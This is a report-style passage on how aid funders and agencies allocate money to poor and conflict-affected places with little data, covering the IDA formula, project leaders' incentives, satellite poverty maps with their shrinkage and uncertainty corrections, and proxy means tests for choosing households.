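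Such cuts follow when a country's average income rises above the limit for low-income countries. Earlier research found that aid from the Bank's fund for poor countries then falls by 92 percent as a share of national income, and total aid by 59 percent. BenYishay and colleagues studied 23 countries that crossed the limit between 1995 and 2010, using 14 measures of district conditions, including night lights, population density and travel time to cities. In an average year, 7.4 percent of districts got a new project. Before the cut, districts with night lights one standard deviation brighter were 1.6 percentage points more likely to get one. Afterwards the difference was about 1.0 point, a change small enough to be due to chance.

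Conflict was the exception. After the cut, districts with more deaths from fighting in 1990–95 became more likely to get projects and received more money. The chance of a new project rose by about 4 percentage points more in districts with any recorded deaths than in districts with none, although that estimate is imprecise. Only 9 percent of districts had any recorded deaths. This is evidence against a general rule that violent places lose aid. But the deaths occurred years before many of the projects, so some of these districts were probably at peace and rebuilding by then. The finding doesn't establish that money went to places where fighting was keeping staff and surveyors out.

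Health aid did not move toward need either. In some versions of the analysis, the regions with the fewest child deaths became more likely to get health projects after the cut. But BenYishay and colleagues could compare regional child deaths with health projects in only six of the 23 countries. The other 17 had no usable surveys from before 1995, so the study could not test whether health aid followed need there.

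### Why project leaders avoid remote areas

If projects in poor districts cost much more, the Bank might have a good reason to put them elsewhere. BenYishay and colleagues found little relationship between a project's cost and local conditions. But records of approved projects are a poor guide to costs because, as Briggs points out, staff may reject the most expensive remote projects before they start. The remaining remote projects would then look no more expensive than urban ones.

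Briggs surveyed the Bank's project leaders to learn about projects that never happened. Each saw five pairs of invented projects whose location, local income, political leanings, budget and implementing partner varied at random. For each pair, they chose which project the government would prefer, which would be easier to get approved, which would be easier to carry out, which would earn a better rating, and which would do more for development.

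The leaders thought projects in poorer and more remote areas would do more good, be easier to get approved, and interest governments somewhat more. The one consistent disadvantage they saw was that these projects would be harder to carry out. One leader described skipping a planned school visit that would have required two and a half days of travel to get there and two to return.

Poor measurement of results does not explain these answers well. Leaders expected the Bank's evaluators to give projects in poor areas better ratings, but they should have expected worse ones if they avoided those areas because success there is hard to document. Leaders who worked mostly in Africa did expect lower ratings in remote areas, which fits the stronger bias toward richer places in Africa, but Briggs had not planned that comparison in advance.

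The leaders' own incentives offer a better explanation. They typically supervise four or five projects at once, and their careers depend more on getting new projects approved than on good ratings. A count of approved projects is exact, but it gives a road near the capital the same weight as a clinic several days away, and the road takes less of the leader's time. As in Baker's model, better measurement would not solve this, but extra credit for difficult projects might.

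The survey has obvious weaknesses. Only 115 of the 2,478 people Briggs wrote to completed it. It records opinions about imaginary projects, and aid workers may like to think that aid does most good among the poorest. The survey also suggests that politics separately influences where aid goes. The leaders believed that governments most wanted projects in the president's hometown, and chose such a project as the government's favourite more than 70 percent of the time. A remote opposition district could therefore lose aid for political reasons unrelated to data.

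### How the World Bank's fund scores countries

The International Development Association, or IDA, is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to 78 of the poorest countries. It has $100 billion for the three years to June 2028 and distributes 58 percent of it mainly by a formula, which World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) sets out. Each country first gets a fixed sum of about $20 million a year. The rest is proportional to:

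population × (income per person)^−0.125 × (performance rating)³

Most of the rating comes from scores that Bank staff give each country on 16 aspects of its policies and institutions, on a scale from 1 to 6. Five of these concern public sector management, such as budgeting and the control of corruption, and their average makes up 68 percent of the rating. The other 11 cover economic, structural and social policies and make up 24 percent. The remaining 8 percent depends on how well the country's current Bank projects are doing.

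Because the formula cubes the rating, performance matters far more than income. Leaving aside the fixed sum, a country rated 3.5 gets 2.7 times as much per person as an equally poor country rated 2.5. Halving a country's income raises its allocation by only 9 percent. To get as much per person as the country rated 3.5, the country rated 2.5 would have to be more than 3,000 times poorer, which is impossible.

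Fragile states score badly because war and weak government damage the things the rating covers. A ministry that has lost its tax offices and payment records will get low marks for raising revenue and managing a budget. This is also partly true by definition, since a low score on the same assessment can put a country on the Bank's list of fragile situations. But a lack of household surveys doesn't lower the rating directly, because staff can score a country without them. The formula mainly penalizes weak institutions, and penalizes poor data only indirectly.

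The justification is that aid does more good where government works well. The evaluators cite a 2000 study by Craig Burnside and David Dollar, which found that aid increased growth only in countries with good fiscal, monetary and trade policies. When William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman added more years and countries in 2004, the result no longer held. In 2009 the Bank's evaluators found that countries with higher ratings and more IDA money per person had improved more, but those countries might have improved faster anyway. The current evaluation checks whether IDA's money goes to countries with better performance and greater need, but it will not test whether this produces more development.

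World Bank projects in fragile settings get worse ratings than its other projects, and the gap widened from 5 percentage points in fiscal years 2015–19 to 8 points in 2020–25, according to the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. Some of the gap probably reflects worse outcomes, because fighting destroys buildings and drives out staff. But evaluators judge a project partly on the evidence that it met its objectives, so a successful project with poor records may also get a low rating. The evaluators list better measurement of results among the improvements these operations need. A first evaluation dealt with how the Bank Group operates in fragile countries, and the evaluators plan to study the outcomes of its work there in fiscal year 2027.

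### Exceptions for fragile countries

IDA has weakened the penalty for low ratings over time. From fiscal year 2009 to 2014, the formula raised the rating to the fifth power, so the country rated 3.5 would have received 5.4 times as much per person as the one rated 2.5. In 2015–17 the exponent was four and the ratio was 3.8. Since 2018 the exponent has been three, which gives today's ratio of 2.7.

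IDA also reserves money for selected fragile countries. A country at risk of serious conflict can get an extra 75 percent on top of its formula allocation, up to $700 million in three years. A country emerging from conflict or a long break with the Bank can get an extra 100 percent, down from 125 percent in the previous two rounds. For a country in intense conflict with a rating below 2.5, IDA calculates the allocation as if the rating were 2.5. If the true rating is 1.5, this multiplies the formula amount by 4.6, but the extra money cannot exceed $400 million.

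These supplements reduce the gap but don't close it. The country rated 3.5 still receives 1.6 times as much per person as the one rated 2.5 when the latter gets the 75 percent supplement, and 1.4 times as much when it gets the 100 percent supplement. From 2018 to 2025, IDA provided $21 billion in supplements, about 12 percent of what it allocated to countries, and the number of recipient countries rose from 7 to 15. In the last two of the three funding rounds in that period, the supplements averaged 37 percent of the recipients' IDA commitments, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group.

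Money set aside for fragile countries can still depend on results that somebody has to verify. A government must make progress on agreed milestones to keep the first two supplements, and IDA reviews the milestones every year. An earlier evaluation found stronger progress on milestones for tangible outcomes than on milestones for early-stage reforms. For countries in intense conflict, the required results are specific to each country and include maintaining basic services and institutions.

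### The share of aid that goes to fragile countries

The best overall figures come from the OECD, whose Development Assistance Committee includes most of the large donor governments. In 2023 these governments gave $70.1 billion to countries with high or extreme fragility, according to the OECD's *The state of responses to crises and fragility*. That was 52 percent of the aid they could assign to particular countries, down from an average of 64.8 percent from 2012 to 2021. The OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) describes many of these donors as risk-averse in fragile settings and warns that this has strategic downsides.

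Ukraine accounts for most of the drop. It received more than one-fifth of the committee's country aid in 2023, and the OECD does not class it as highly fragile. Excluding Ukraine, at least 65 percent of the money went to countries with high or extreme fragility, about the same as before. Donors were responding to a new war in Europe, so the lower share is weak evidence that they were turning away from places where they could not measure outcomes.

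The humanitarian share of aid to these countries also rose, from 26 percent in 2020 to 31 percent in 2023. Since 2019, aid for public sector policy and administration as part of peacebuilding has fallen by 79 percent, and aid for courts and legal systems by 66 percent. The results of both are hard to measure, whereas a relief agency can count the people it feeds. But support for international peacekeeping fell even more, by 84 percent, and the end of aid to Afghanistan's government after the Taliban takeover in 2021 probably explains part of the decline.

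Total aid has since fallen sharply. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that donor governments' direct aid to fragile states will be 34 percent lower in 2026 than in 2024. The projected drop is 37.9 percent for fragile countries in sub-Saharan Africa, almost the same as the 37.2 percent for the whole region, and 31 percent for upper-middle-income countries.

The OECD's projections of aid cuts cannot show whether donors are shifting aid away from fragile states. The OECD assumed that each donor would divide its aid among groups of recipients in the same proportions as in 2024, so the projected cuts differ between groups only because some donors are cutting more than others. If a government protected its programmes in stable countries and closed those in violent ones, the projections would not show it. The detailed records for 2025, due in December 2026, are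 the first that could.

National totals also hide differences within each country. The OECD notes that donors may overlook areas of conflict inside a country. A country could receive a generous total, with nearly all of it spent around the capital.

### Where humanitarian agencies work

Humanitarian agencies have a stronger duty than development banks to go where need is greatest. Secure Access in Volatile Environments, a three-year study by Humanitarian Outcomes and the Global Public Policy Institute that ended in 2016, examined whether they do so in Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and Syria. The researchers compared the locations of agencies' work with those of attacks and other violence, and asked aid workers and local people about access.

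The study found that agencies were less present where danger was greater, and that aid coverage did not match need. Only a small group of international organizations regularly worked in the most violent areas. The others tended to cluster in safer parts of the same countries. Besides the number of attacks, agencies had to consider which armed groups would let them in and whether donors would accept dealings with those groups.

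A count of agencies is an imperfect measure of aid. One large organization can deliver more food than ten small ones, and agencies in dangerous areas may keep their presence quiet to protect staff. But where few agencies are present, few people can report what is needed, which makes the next assessment of the area less reliable, as in the theory of learning only where one acts.

In these records, the effects of danger are very hard to separate from those of poor measurement. Suppose an armed group takes over a district. Aid workers and surveyors leave because of the risk, transport becomes more expensive, and foreign governments worry that the group will seize supplies. Aid falls, but a map of agencies and attacks cannot show how much each of these causes contributed. The Secure Access study was not designed to compare equally dangerous and costly districts that differ only in their data.

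### Targets that are easy to check

Measurement can also affect what donors try to achieve. In *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, Mark Buntaine, Bradley Parks and Benjamin Buch (2017) studied World Bank projects meant to strengthen environmental institutions. The Bank can easily verify that a government has passed a pollution law or opened an environment agency by a set date. It takes longer to find out whether the agency stops factories from polluting rivers. Buntaine and colleagues argue that tying loans to measurable reforms encourages governments to choose targets that are easy to verify. The projects then reward governments more for creating institutions than for making them work.

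This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, except that the agent helps choose the measure. It can also occur in well-measured places. A country with excellent statistics could open an agency that does nothing, though outsiders would be more likely to notice.

Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) examines when strict reporting helps or hurts aid projects. Honig assembled success ratings for more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. Some of these agencies let field staff adapt projects as conditions change, while others hold them to numerical targets and close supervision from headquarters. In unpredictable settings, projects held up better when agencies gave field staff more freedom. Tight control was less of a disadvantage, and sometimes an advantage, where conditions were stable and results were easy to verify, as with building a road.

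Honig's work suggests that a donor could harm a fragile country without cutting its aid. If headquarters demands a fixed number of training sessions each quarter, staff may keep running them after the trainees have fled. But the nine agencies differ in many ways besides their reporting rules, and they rate the success of their own projects. Honig also compared British and American projects in Liberia and South Africa. These comparisons make the mechanism more believable but cover only a few cases.

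The World Bank states in its plan for the current round of IDA that IDA's support goes to the places that are hardest to reach, but the district records above do not support that claim. The Bank has also adopted a scorecard with 22 results indicators to focus more on measured results and less on the volume of lending. That could help, since the pressure to lend is part of what keeps project leaders near cities. But one of the Bank's targets is to provide health and nutrition services to 1.5 billion people by 2030, and a person near a hospital counts as much toward it as one in a remote village. The scorecard does report results separately for fragile countries, so managers will at least be able to see if those countries fall behind.

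### Funders that follow the evidence

An impact evaluation estimates what a programme achieved by comparing people who received it with similar people who did not. Drew Cameron, Anjini Mishra and Annette Brown (2016) found 2,259 impact evaluations of development programmes published between 1981 and 2012, many of them in a few countries such as India. An evaluation usually needs a partner organization, repeated surveys and several years of reasonable stability. A funder that pays only for programmes with strong evidence could therefore unintentionally favour stable places.

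GiveWell, an American organization that directs donations to charities it considers highly cost-effective, has defended its preference for strong evidence. In a 2011 essay, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that donors should lower a high but uncertain estimate of a programme's impact toward what typical programmes achieve.

Suppose typical programmes produce 10 years of healthy life per $1,000, with a standard deviation of 5. A programme in a stable country has an estimate of 25 with a standard error of 3. One in a war zone has an estimate of 30 with a standard error of 15. Shrinking the estimates toward the average of 10 reduces the first to 21 and the second to 12, so the funder chooses the stable country. That is the better choice unless programmes in war zones typically achieve more, for example because many more children are dying there.

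Choosing programmes by cost-effectiveness can also direct money to fragile places. GiveWell puts great weight on preventing deaths of young children, and a malaria programme usually prevents more deaths for the same money where more children die, so GiveWell has supported large programmes in Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Chad. Aid per person might be higher in these countries than in calmer ones with fewer child deaths, even if the data are worse.

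A funder can also pay for the missing evidence. GiveWell supported a randomized trial of New Incentives, a charity that gives parents in northern Nigeria small cash payments when they bring infants for vaccination. The research organization IDinsight ran the trial in Jigawa, Katsina and Zamfara, and GiveWell later recommended the charity to donors. Nigeria's national health survey lost the most clusters to insecurity in Zamfara in both 2018 and 2023–24, so a careful trial can be possible in parts of a state where a national survey is difficult. But the programme depends on clinics being open and staff being able to reach them.

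## Satellite poverty maps checked against surveys

Satellites photograph districts that interviewers cannot enter, so a map based on satellite images could give the closed district in the opening example its own estimate instead of its neighbours' average. But a model first has to learn from surveys what wealth and poverty look like from above, and Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their review *Poverty Mapping* that the most deprived places often have the least survey data. A map could therefore fill the gaps in the surveys, or it could look complete while its estimates are unreliable in the same places.

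### How researchers make and test a map

*Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) maps wealth across Africa. It starts with data from the Demographic and Health Surveys, covering about 70,000 clusters in 38 countries from about 1990 to 2020. Each cluster is roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Each household has a score on the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them, including a television, a car and a flush toilet. The researchers averaged the scores in each cluster. These averages measure possessions, which can differ from income or consumption.

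The researchers then matched each neighbourhood with daytime satellite images and images of lights at night, covering the surrounding square, 6.72 km on each side. They trained a model to predict the wealth score from the images and tested it on other surveyed neighbourhoods, far enough from the training ones that the images did not overlap. They then applied the model to every populated part of the continent, including places that no survey team had visited.

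Researchers usually report a map's accuracy as R², the share of the variation in surveyed wealth that the predictions explain. The World Bank notes that advocates often cite a high R² as evidence of a map's quality. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (2020), which covered about 20,000 African villages, reports an R² of 0.70 in countries that supplied no training data. Pettersson and colleagues reached 0.75. Even with an R² of 0.75, a quarter of the variance is unexplained, so the typical error is half the standard deviation of wealth (the square root of a quarter is a half).

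Accuracy also varies by country. *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources* (Marty and Duhaut, 2024) combined satellite images with data from Facebook and OpenStreetMap in 59 countries. The models explained 55 percent of the variation in neighbourhood wealth on average, but only 14 percent in the worst country and 85 percent in the best. They did better in lower-income countries.

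Changes in wealth over time were much harder to predict. Marty and Duhaut's models explained 4 percent of the variation in these changes across neighbourhoods and 6 percent across districts. The 2020 African study explained up to half of the variation across districts, so the studies disagree about how large the problem is. Images can miss a sudden loss, because a family that has just lost its harvest or its wages usually still has the same house.

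### Differences between town and country

Satellite images show clearly whether a place is urban or rural. Since towns are richer on average, a model can score well across a country mainly by telling the two apart. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested how much such models learn beyond this distinction. They used survey or census data from Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country they trained a model on a random three-quarters of the areas, predicted wealth in the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

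Across whole countries, the correlation between predicted and true wealth rankings ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and from 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, the correlation was substantially lower within urban areas, rural areas or both than across the whole country. A charity that works only in villages should therefore not rely on a map's national accuracy figure.

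Aiken and colleagues then simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of areas. Using the satellite predictions, they found 54 to 71 percent of these areas, depending on the country. In eight countries, the share of aid going to rural areas was 1 to 5 percentage points smaller than it would have been with the survey data, and in the Philippines and the United States it was 2 to 3 points larger.

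Predictions from satellite maps tend toward the national average, so rural areas look richer than they are and lose aid. A model that relies on buildings and roads as signs of wealth can also make the opposite error, overlooking poor people in cities and moving aid to the countryside. This second error seems to dominate in the Philippines and the United States, where the link between wealth and urban location is relatively weak.

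To test whether the satellite images caused the rural losses, the researchers also added random errors of the same average size to the true wealth figures. In most countries this made rural areas look even richer, relative to urban ones, than the satellite predictions did. Any equally inaccurate measure would therefore cause most of the rural losses in those countries. These losses are also small compared with the programme's total errors, since it missed 29 to 46 percent of the poorest areas.

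A fund can correct the skew by adjusting urban and rural predictions separately, so that each group has the right average, or by setting the share of aid that goes to each group. The second method brought the rural share close to the correct one in all ten countries. The first helped in many countries but could make things worse where the map already missed the urban poor. Both methods need reliable information on which places are urban. When the researchers predicted this from the same satellite images, neither method helped much.

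### Why the poorest places look richer than they are

The pull toward the average is the shrinkage described in the theory section, and Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, measured it in African wealth maps. They took surveyed neighbourhoods that the model had not trained on and fitted a straight line:

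predicted wealth = k × true wealth + m

If the predictions had no shrinkage, k would be 1 and m would be 0. The average k was 0.79, so when two neighbourhoods truly differ by 10 points, their predictions differ by only 7.9 on average. If m is 6.3, predictions are right on average for neighbourhoods with a true score of 30, but a neighbourhood with a true score of 10 is predicted to score about 14, and one with a true score of 70 about 62.

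Most of this shrinkage comes from predicting well with limited information. If neighbourhoods given the same prediction, such as 14, have that score on average, k equals R², which was between 0.74 and 0.76 for these models. Even then, the poorest neighbourhoods receive a range of predictions, nearly all of them too high, so a fixed cut-off leaves many of them out.

The simpler of the paper's two corrections reverses the line:

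corrected wealth = (predicted wealth − m) / k

This turns the prediction of 14.2 back into 10. The correction works well for its intended use, comparing averages of large groups. The researchers wanted to estimate the effects of aid projects, which shrinkage makes look smaller than they are. In simulations, uncorrected predictions recovered about 54 percent of a project's effect, while corrected ones recovered about 101 percent.

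The linear correction is less useful to a fund that has to choose individual places. It divides random errors by 0.79 as well, which makes them 27 percent larger. It doesn't change the order of the neighbourhoods, so a fund that helps the poorest fifth would choose the same ones as before.

The other correction, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, makes a different adjustment at each level of predicted wealth:

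corrected wealth = (predicted wealth + s² × g) / k

Here s² is the variance of the random error in the predictions, and g is the slope of the logarithm of the predictions' density. g is positive where slightly higher predictions are more common and negative where they are less common. When testing this correction, the researchers set k to 1 to isolate the effect of the local adjustment. They report that for district averages, the correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points.

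That improvement does not follow from the formula as printed. With k set to 1, the formula raises predictions below the most common value and lowers those above it, which should add to the shrinkage. The linear correction does not have this problem.

Researchers can also change how they train the model. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud tried a method that penalizes the model when its predictions for any fifth of the wealth range are too high or too low on average. The predictions became less biased at the extremes of wealth, with the slope rising to 0.99, but less accurate overall, with R² falling to between 0.67 and 0.70.

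All these methods need surveyed neighbourhoods to measure the shrinkage. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, examined predictions for unsurveyed parts of East Africa. Their models overestimated welfare in poor regions, in rural areas and in places that depend on a single economic sector, and tended to underestimate it in richer, more urban and more diverse economies. Statistical methods that account for location made the maps more accurate overall, but only marginally where the models were already weak. Ru and colleagues conclude that researchers need more representative training surveys and better satellite measures for poor and rural places.

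### How uncertain a single estimate is

A fund deciding about one village needs to know how wrong the village's estimate could be. Pettersson and colleagues therefore had their model predict a range for each neighbourhood that should contain the true score 90 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance that the score falls below the range and a 5 percent chance that it falls above. In tests, the ranges contained the true score only 79.5 percent of the time, so the model was overconfident.

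The researchers corrected this with conformal prediction. They set aside a calibration set of surveyed neighbourhoods that the model had not trained on, and measured how far the true scores fell outside the predicted ranges. They then widened every range by the amount needed to capture 90 percent of the scores in the calibration set. The method works with any model, as long as the new neighbourhoods resemble those in the calibration set.

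After this correction, the median range was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point scale. Centred on the average score, such a range runs from about 18 to 47. Households at the lower end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators. About 40 percent of surveyed neighbourhoods fall within that range. Since other satellite models have similar or lower accuracy, the researchers expect them to be about as uncertain, even if their makers publish only a single figure for each place.

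The uncertainty leads to many wrong decisions when a programme uses a fixed poverty line. The researchers set the line at a score of 20 and compared four ways of sorting neighbourhoods. One method, point prediction, sorts every neighbourhood by the model's single best estimate. The other three use ranges and leave a neighbourhood undecided if its range includes 20. These three are designed to misclassify at most 5 percent of the neighbourhoods on each side of the line.

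| Method | Poor neighbourhoods placed above the line | Better-off neighbourhoods placed below it | Neighbourhoods decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point predictions | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own ranges | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard conformal ranges | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Ranges calibrated for the line | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Point predictions wrongly exclude a fifth of the neighbourhoods below the line. The standard conformal ranges avoid nearly all such errors but leave two-thirds of the neighbourhoods undecided. They allow for every kind of error, including some that don't affect the decision, such as a rich neighbourhood being even richer than predicted.

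Pettersson and colleagues' own method, in the last row, guards only against placing a neighbourhood on the wrong side of the line. Suppose the lower end of the model's range is above 23 for only 5 percent of surveyed neighbourhoods that are truly below 20. A fund that excludes a neighbourhood only when the lower end is above 23 will then wrongly exclude about 5 percent of the poor ones. The researchers set a separate limit in the same way for neighbourhoods above the line.

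On the researchers' map, the width of the uncertainty ranges varies by region but has no clear link with wealth. Most of North Africa, which is relatively rich, has wide ranges, for example, though Egypt does not. This is evidence against a general rule that satellite estimates are least certain where people are poorest. It is compatible with the findings on shrinkage, because estimates for poor places can be too high on average without being more scattered. But the ranges reflect errors in places that survey teams reached, so they may be too narrow for places the teams could not reach.

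### When to give, withhold or survey

A fund can use a poverty map to decide which neighbourhoods to survey. Pettersson and colleagues turned their method into a procedure for distributing aid this way, called Screen And Follow up with Error control, or SAFE. The fund first decides what share of eligible neighbourhoods it is willing to leave out. If the map then shows with enough confidence that a neighbourhood is above the line, the fund withholds aid, and if it shows with enough confidence that the neighbourhood is below, the fund gives aid without a survey. The fund surveys the remaining neighbourhoods and gives aid to those that are eligible.

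The fund still has to decide how much confidence it needs before giving aid without a survey. Requiring more confidence means spending more on surveys but less on neighbourhoods that do not qualify. SAFE tests different confidence levels on the calibration data and uses the one that leaves the most aid for each eligible neighbourhood.

In an invented example, a fund has $100,000 for 1,000 neighbourhoods, of which 250 are eligible, and a survey costs $100 per neighbourhood. The fund accepts leaving out 5 percent of the eligible ones. The procedure rules out 500 neighbourhoods (12 eligible), gives aid without a survey to 200 (158 eligible), and surveys the other 300 (80 eligible). The surveys cost $30,000, and the remaining $70,000 is split among the 200 neighbourhoods aided without a survey and the 80 found eligible, which get $250 each. If the fund instead gave equal amounts to a random 95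 percent of all neighbourhoods without surveying them, each would get about $105. If it surveyed a random 95 percent, it would have only $5,000 left, or about $21 for each eligible neighbourhood it found.

The researchers simulated the procedure in 17 African countries with surveys completed after 2020. For each country, they used a model trained only on other countries and counted the poorest quarter of the surveyed neighbourhoods as eligible. They varied the permitted exclusion rate from 0 to 30 percent. At every rate, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood on average than giving to everyone, surveying everyone or using standard conformal ranges. As the permitted rate rose, SAFE came close to delivering as much as a fund that already knew which neighbourhoods were eligible.

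The size of the advantage depends on the assumed budget. As in the invented example, the researchers set the total budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a fund that surveyed all of them would have nothing left to give. With ten times as much money, the fund in the example would do best to survey all 500 neighbourhoods it had not ruled out. The map would then increase the amount it could give each eligible neighbourhood by only about 5 percent, from about $3,810 if it surveyed 95 percent of the country to about $3,990.

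SAFE mostly assigned aid directly to poorer rural areas, no aid to dense city centres, and survey teams to smaller cities and the edges of towns. This is encouraging for remote villages, many of which would receive aid without waiting for a survey.

The limit on exclusion errors, however, holds only if the calibration neighbourhoods resemble those where the fund will use the map. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent calibration survey in every region where a programme operates, but surveyors cannot enter a district closed by fighting. The limit is also an average. If 90 percent of eligible neighbourhoods are in accessible areas and the procedure wrongly excludes 2 percent of them, it could exclude 32 percent of those in closed areas and still meet an overall limit of 5 percent.

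The other difficulty is that no team can survey the undecided neighbourhoods. In the simulations, a team could reach any neighbourhood for the same price, but the fund needs a rule for places it cannot visit. If it withholds aid until a survey is possible, closed districts will lose out again. If it gives aid to undecided places without a survey, some money will go to people who don't qualify, but the lack of a survey will no longer count against the district.

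### Better targeting in Nigeria

The best evidence in favour of satellite maps comes from Nigeria. When COVID-19 arrived, the government wanted to send cash to poor people, but it had no complete register of them, and reliable poverty figures existed only for whole states. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) tested whether a map that combined satellite images with other geographic data could find the poorest of the country's 8,808 wards.

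They compared it with the 2018 Demographic and Health Survey, which covered households in only 13.8 percent of wards. For the other wards, they assumed that the government would use the average of surveyed households in the same local government area or, if there were none, elsewhere in the same state. This is close to what the fund in the opening example did. They tested both methods against a separate survey of 22,110 households from 2018 and 2019, which had not been used to make the map.

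In their main simulation, everyone in the selected wards received cash, and the programme had money for about 7.3 million people, equal to a tenth of Nigeria's poor. Selecting wards with the map resulted in 92 percent of recipients being poor, compared with 79 percent using the survey and its borrowed averages. Using the map would therefore have brought aid to nearly a million more poor people with the same budget. In a similar simulation, 41 percent of recipients were extremely poor with the map, compared with 31 percent with the survey.

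The map's gain came from covering wards that had no survey data. In wards with their own data, the survey and the map did equally well. The survey did better at targeting whole states, where it has plenty of data, with 80 percent of recipients being poor compared with 68 percent for the map. Smythe and Blumenstock found no sign that the map increased disparities by religion or by the sex of the head of household. The government used the map to choose areas for an emergency programme that began paying in January 2021 and was to reach a million people, mainly the urban poor.

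This is direct evidence that a satellite map can reduce the harm from missing surveys. But most of the wards without data were left out by chance, because Nigeria has several times as many wards as the survey had clusters. The researchers imitated this by deleting the survey figures of randomly chosen wards, and did not test what happens when data are missing because of violence. The map was also trained partly on the 2018 survey, with its gap in Borno.

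The survey used to judge the map also had gaps. It reached no households in about 9 percent of local government areas and 77 percent of wards, so nobody could check the map there. Where Smythe and Blumenstock could check it, the map was nearly as accurate in wards without training data as in those with it, but its accuracy fell in very remote regions. They warn against replacing surveys with maps, since the map needed a good survey to train it.

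### Areas affected by conflict

A good test of a poverty map for closed districts would hide all the data from a conflict area, predict poverty there using data from the rest of the country, and compare the predictions with measured poverty. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* for Sri Lanka, whose north was a main battleground in the civil war that ended in 2009. The 2012 census covered the whole country, so they could calculate a household asset index for each of nearly 14,000 small divisions. They trained models to find the poorest divisions from satellite data and 2013 records from two mobile-phone companies.

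When the training data included divisions from every province, the best models found 83 percent of the poorest quarter of divisions. Choosing the divisions with the least light at night would have found 45 percent. The researchers then removed one province at a time from the training data and had the model identify the poorest quarter of divisions in the removed province. The model found 94 percent of them in Western Province, which includes Colombo. In Northern Province it found 46 percent, the worst result of the nine provinces but better than the 25 percent expected from choosing at random.

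This fits the worry that maps work worst in areas where fighting has kept surveyors out. But the result comes from one province in one country, and the researchers did not establish the cause. The province could also differ from the rest of the country in livelihoods, infrastructure and phone coverage. The model also did badly in North Central and Uva provinces, where it found 59 and 58 percent. The test measures how well the model ranks divisions within a province. On the researchers' national map, the north still appears poor, so a national fund could send it a fair share of aid but choose the wrong villages.

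Algama and colleagues also found that errors were about 11 percent larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. The divisions that differed most include rich places among poor ones as well as poor places among rich ones. If the pattern holds elsewhere, errors could also be larger for settlements of displaced people next to better-off towns. Giving the model information on how each division's satellite data differed from its neighbours' had almost no effect.

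A model can also fail when applied to a very different country, even one at peace. *How AI and Satellites are Transforming Poverty Analysis*, from Development Asia, describes an Asian Development Bank project that trained a model on Indonesia and applied it to the Maldives. The predictions were poor, in part because even the highest poverty rate observed in the Maldives was below the Indonesian median. The model needed local data to adjust to the lower range. The 2020 African study had much better results in countries without training data, perhaps because its models were trained on many countries instead of one.

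Agencies and researchers already use satellite data in places where local data are scarce or absent. *Estimation of Poverty in Somalia Using Innovative Methodologies* reports that the Somali High Frequency Survey used satellite images and other geographic data to estimate poverty in completely inaccessible areas. Ndungu (2026) applies wealth patterns learned elsewhere to settlements of displaced people and their hosts in South Sudan, to help agencies set priorities where surveys are missing or out of date.

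An estimate for an area closed to interviewers may be better than the neighbours' average, but nobody can measure its error while the area stays closed. War can also change how wealth looks from above. Houses may stand intact after their owners have fled or lost their livestock, and a town whose residents still have savings may go dark because a power line is down. Once interviewers can return, researchers could compare the predictions made during the fighting with a new survey. They would have to allow for changes since the fighting ended, but the comparison would show whether the map had understated need there.

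## Field studies of how households are chosen for aid

After an agency picks a district, it still has to pick households. It can score them with a formula, estimate their poverty from phone records, ask their neighbours, or choose the ones it expects to gain the most. In field tests in Indonesia and Togo, each of the first three methods missed about half of the poor. Choosing by expected gain raises a different problem, because the households that gain the most are often not the poorest.

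### How a formula misses the poorest households

To build a proxy means test, statisticians start with a survey that records both consumption and easily observed traits, then run a regression to find the weights that best predict consumption from the traits. Interviewers then visit every household in the programme area and record only the traits, and the agency uses the weights to predict each household's consumption. For the field trial in *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), the Indonesian government used 49 traits, including wall type, motorbikes and the education of the household head, with separate weights for each district. On average the formulas explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption.

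Suppose consumption in a country follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the poorest fifth of households consume less than 83. A household that consumes 67 is poorer than 95 percent of the country. If the formula explains half of the variation in consumption, shrinkage pulls its predictions halfway to the mean on average, and the average prediction for households that consume 67 is 84, just above the cutoff of 83. An agency that helps every household with a prediction below 83 will miss 52 percent of the households that consume 67. It will help only 12 percent of the population and miss 61 percent of the poorest fifth. If it instead helps the fifth of households with the lowest predictions, it will miss 43 percent of the poorest fifth.

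Like satellite images, the traits can miss a sudden loss of income, for example when a parent falls ill and stops working. *Predicting poverty and malnutrition for targeting, mapping, monitoring, and early warning* (McBride, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) discusses adding traits that follow current consumption more closely, such as how much meat a family ate last week. A formula that includes these traits may find more of the people who are poor now, but it will also include more people whose poverty is temporary.

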